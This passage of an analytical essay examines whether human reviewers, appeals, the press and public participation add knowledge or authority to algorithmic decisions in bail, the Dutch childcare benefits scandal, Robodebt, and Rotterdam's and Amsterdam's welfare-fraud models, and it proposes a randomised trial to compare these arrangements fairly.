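Reviewers who add little are a bigger problem because people often don't decide well on their own. The strongest evidence of poor human decisions comes from a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) discusses it alongside later research on courts.

Kleinberg's team had to compare judges with a program without knowing how detained defendants would have behaved. They could do so because the court assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency. In an invented example, two judges each receive 100 defendants. The lenient one releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear in court, and the strict one releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known because they were released, and let the program detain the ten it rates riskiest. If six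 of those ten had failed to appear, the remaining 80 include 12 who did, three fewer than among the strict judge's 80.

The simulated program could cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or detain up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The additional people detained by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the top. A program trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, probably because it reproduced what they had in common and left out much of the inconsistency. This suggests that some of what individual judges added was noise.

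These figures depend on several assumptions. The law in that court required judges to consider only the defendant's risk, so the researchers could treat a detention as a prediction. Sentencing judges also consider punishment and deterrence, so researchers who studied sentencing in a similar way could mistake a difference in values for an error. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers had to test different assumptions about how they would have behaved if released. The simulation also assumes that the program makes the final decision in every case, whereas courts that use risk scores let judges overrule them.

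Using the same data with weaker assumptions, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made such mistakes gave better results than human decisions alone. The effect of replacing them in all cases depended on how one weighs detention against crime.

The gains have not appeared in practice. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, some judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist of nine factors. They followed the recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without them. A separate analysis found that the checklist's recommendations produced more false alarms than the judges did unaided, so always following them would have made decisions harsher.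 The lack of improvement may therefore not be due to judges overruling good advice. We can infer little from the trial about the more complex program in Kleinberg's simulation, which no court has tested in this way.

Overrides can reflect prejudice as well as knowledge. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. But Angelova and colleagues (2025) found some judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm. The researchers collected further facts from case reports, including aggravating circumstances and homelessness. Adding these facts made the better judges' decisions easier to predict, but the worse judges' decisions harder to predict. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state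 address, which is only weakly related to misconduct.

The study included only 62 judges, so it is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it is still the most direct evidence that some people use relevant facts that a score leaves out. It also shows why an agency can't assume that its own reviewers do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions, and they find little sign that judges rely on them too much. This differs from Green's view that officials defer to scores, though it supports his doubt that overrides reliably help.

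### Appeals, courts and the press

Unlike a review, an appeal lets the affected person speak. In two large benefit scandals, people brought out facts that the agencies' data had not shown, but this took years, and most of the harm had already happened.

The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republished a joint press investigation, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The tax authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

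In 2014 the lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that the authority had stopped payments to many parents who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's conduct in 2017. From 2018, members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws revealed more of what had happened inside the authority. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month.

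The authority's records could show that a parent's paperwork was incomplete, but not that the parent had acted honestly. No single file showed that officials had treated an agency's clients as suspects all at once, but González Pérez could see this because she had many of the files. Parents who appealed could explain their circumstances, but until October 2019 a true explanation did not help those who could not account for part of the costs, because the highest administrative court accepted that they had to repay everything.

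Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a fixed calculation instead of a learned model. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 between July and December, then claimed unemployment benefit from January to June. The calculation would give an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so the person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while out of work. The yearly total was correct but didn't show when the person had earned the money. The agency left people to find old payslips and prove they had reported their income correctly.

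Complaints reached the newspapers by the end of 2016. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither challenged such rulings in a higher court nor stopped the scheme. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients could not easily learn about the rulings. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in May 2020 it announced it would refund about 470,000 debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned about the legal problem before the scheme began.

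The tribunal in this case had the knowledge and authority to correct one person's debt, but its finding did not reach the people who ran the calculation. An appeal system can help later applicants only if somebody counts the successful appeals, publishes the reasons and has the power to change the rule. Affected people may sense this limit. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly.

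Journalists can find patterns across cases but usually cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a two-year effort to obtain the training data, model and code of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system. The city agreed to share the outline of its algorithm and sent the training data by accident, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). The investigation found the system biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city suspended it. Lighthouse Reports adds that Rotterdam had never run code designed to test for such bias. The press found evidence that was already in the data but that the city had not looked for, rather than supplying a fact the data lacked.

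### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model that screened applications for social assistance. The city left out gender, nationality and age, chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular features, and consulted outside experts. In the model's Algorithm Register entry, the city promised that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

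The city also tested the model on recent applications before using it. Investigators re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these error rates for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
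| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants are worse off in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the second row as its measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, it then gave less weight in training to past cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to cases that had not. This nearly removed the gap on the chosen measure but widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

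The city had first presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and their advocates. In response to their comments, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and its elected councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

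In the 2023 pilot, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess, but the low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. The official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023.

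The caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace showed the same bias. The city had measured their decisions in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It went back to relying on caseworkers when it stopped the pilot, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always known that the old process discriminated.

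The pilot is weaker evidence than it might seem about how the model compares with staff. The press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a plan for a person to review the same applications as the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, any comparison of accuracy was between different sets of applicants.

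The Participation Council contributed knowledge but had no power to stop the project. It foresaw the risk of discrimination and asked whether the screening was justified at all, a question that no bias test covered. Advocates also named problems that a fraud model could not address, such as the rising cost of living and the duty to document every change of circumstances. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) correctly says that the council gave "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but it omits the council's main advice. In January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council because, according to the Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The city would consult organisations that represent recipients until it had a new arrangement.

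### Public input to a model's principles

Chatbot companies have tried participation on a larger scale. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The rules with enough support across different groups of voters became a list of principles. This list overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic's staff had written, and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

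The exercise showed that developers can turn public opinions into a working model, but the organisers decided which proposals to merge or discard and how much agreement was enough. Participants had no say over Anthropic's commercial models, and the company added only one principle drawn from this work, on respect for people with disabilities, when it released Claude 3 in 2024. OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people in different countries to judge model answers and comparing their views with its Model Spec. Like Anthropic, it kept the final decision for itself, and it adopted some of the changes participants suggested.

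Voting on proposals records opinions without much discussion. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a more deliberative method, using a language model as a mediator for small groups in the United Kingdom. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several statements meant to express common ground, predicted how each member would rank them, and applied a voting rule to those rankings to choose which draft to present. Members then criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

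This is a better use of prediction than having a system vote on people's behalf, because the members could read the statement, object to it and reject it. The system produced information about what a group could agree on. It did not check the members' facts, so if none of them had ever claimed benefits, their common ground would contain nothing about what an investigation is like. Nobody was obliged to act on the statements either. A city could give such a group real power over a policy, but the statement's authority would then come from the city's decision, not from the quality of the mediation.

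### Knowledge, authority or neither

Appeals have the best claim to add both knowledge and authority, provided that the person learns the reason for the decision, the tribunal may act on the person's explanation, and its findings reach whoever can change the rule. If the tribunal may not act on the explanation, the appeal adds only authority. For years the Dutch court upheld repayment demands without letting the parents' circumstances count. If the findings do not reach anyone who can change the rule, they affect only the case being heard, as happened with the Australian tribunal.

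The press and advisory councils contribute knowledge but have very little authority. They were right about Rotterdam and Amsterdam, but each city could decide whether to listen. The same is true of public input on a chatbot's principles, as long as the company can ignore it.

Human reviewers are the least dependable source of what the data lack. Some of the judges in Angelova's study clearly added knowledge. In the randomised trial, the judges added authority, since the law entrusts bail to them, but the advice did not measurably improve their decisions. A caseworker who sees only what the program saw, has a few minutes and must justify every disagreement adds neither knowledge nor authority, and makes the decision in name only.

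This supports much of Green's proposal to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. Amsterdam did much of the first step but little of the second, since neither the Participation Council nor the elected councillors had to approve the pilot. Requiring approval would have forced the city to answer the Participation Council's objection before spending about half a million euros, though it would not have guaranteed a good decision.

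### A fair comparison

Most of the evidence compares one arrangement with an idealised version of another. Critics compare a real program with officials who are assumed to be attentive, while defenders compare a simulated program with real judges. A fair comparison would give the same cases to the system, to officials, and to officials using the system with a working appeals process.

A welfare office could assign new applications at random to the three procedures. For every application, it would also record what the model would have decided and what an official would have decided without seeing the model's score, so that it could compare the two case by case. The office could not simulate the appeal on paper, because an appeal depends on what applicants say once they learn the reason for a decision. It would have to tell them that reason, help them appeal and give the tribunal power to correct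 the result.

Investigators who do not know which procedure handled an application would then examine a random sample from each procedure, including applications that nobody flagged and decisions that nobody appealed. Without these cases, the selective-labels problem would return, and everyone who did not appeal would count as correctly treated. To measure directly how much knowledge officials and appeals add, the investigators should also record every fact that changed a decision and whether it had been in the data.

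The office would need to measure how well its staff correct errors instead of assuming a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in American food benefits, assumes in its main version that staff correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags. Its results are sensitive to that figure, partly because a flagged case gets no further ordinary review if the correction fails.

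Finally, before the trial, the managers would have to say how they will weigh the errors found against wrongful investigations, delays and the cost of appeals.
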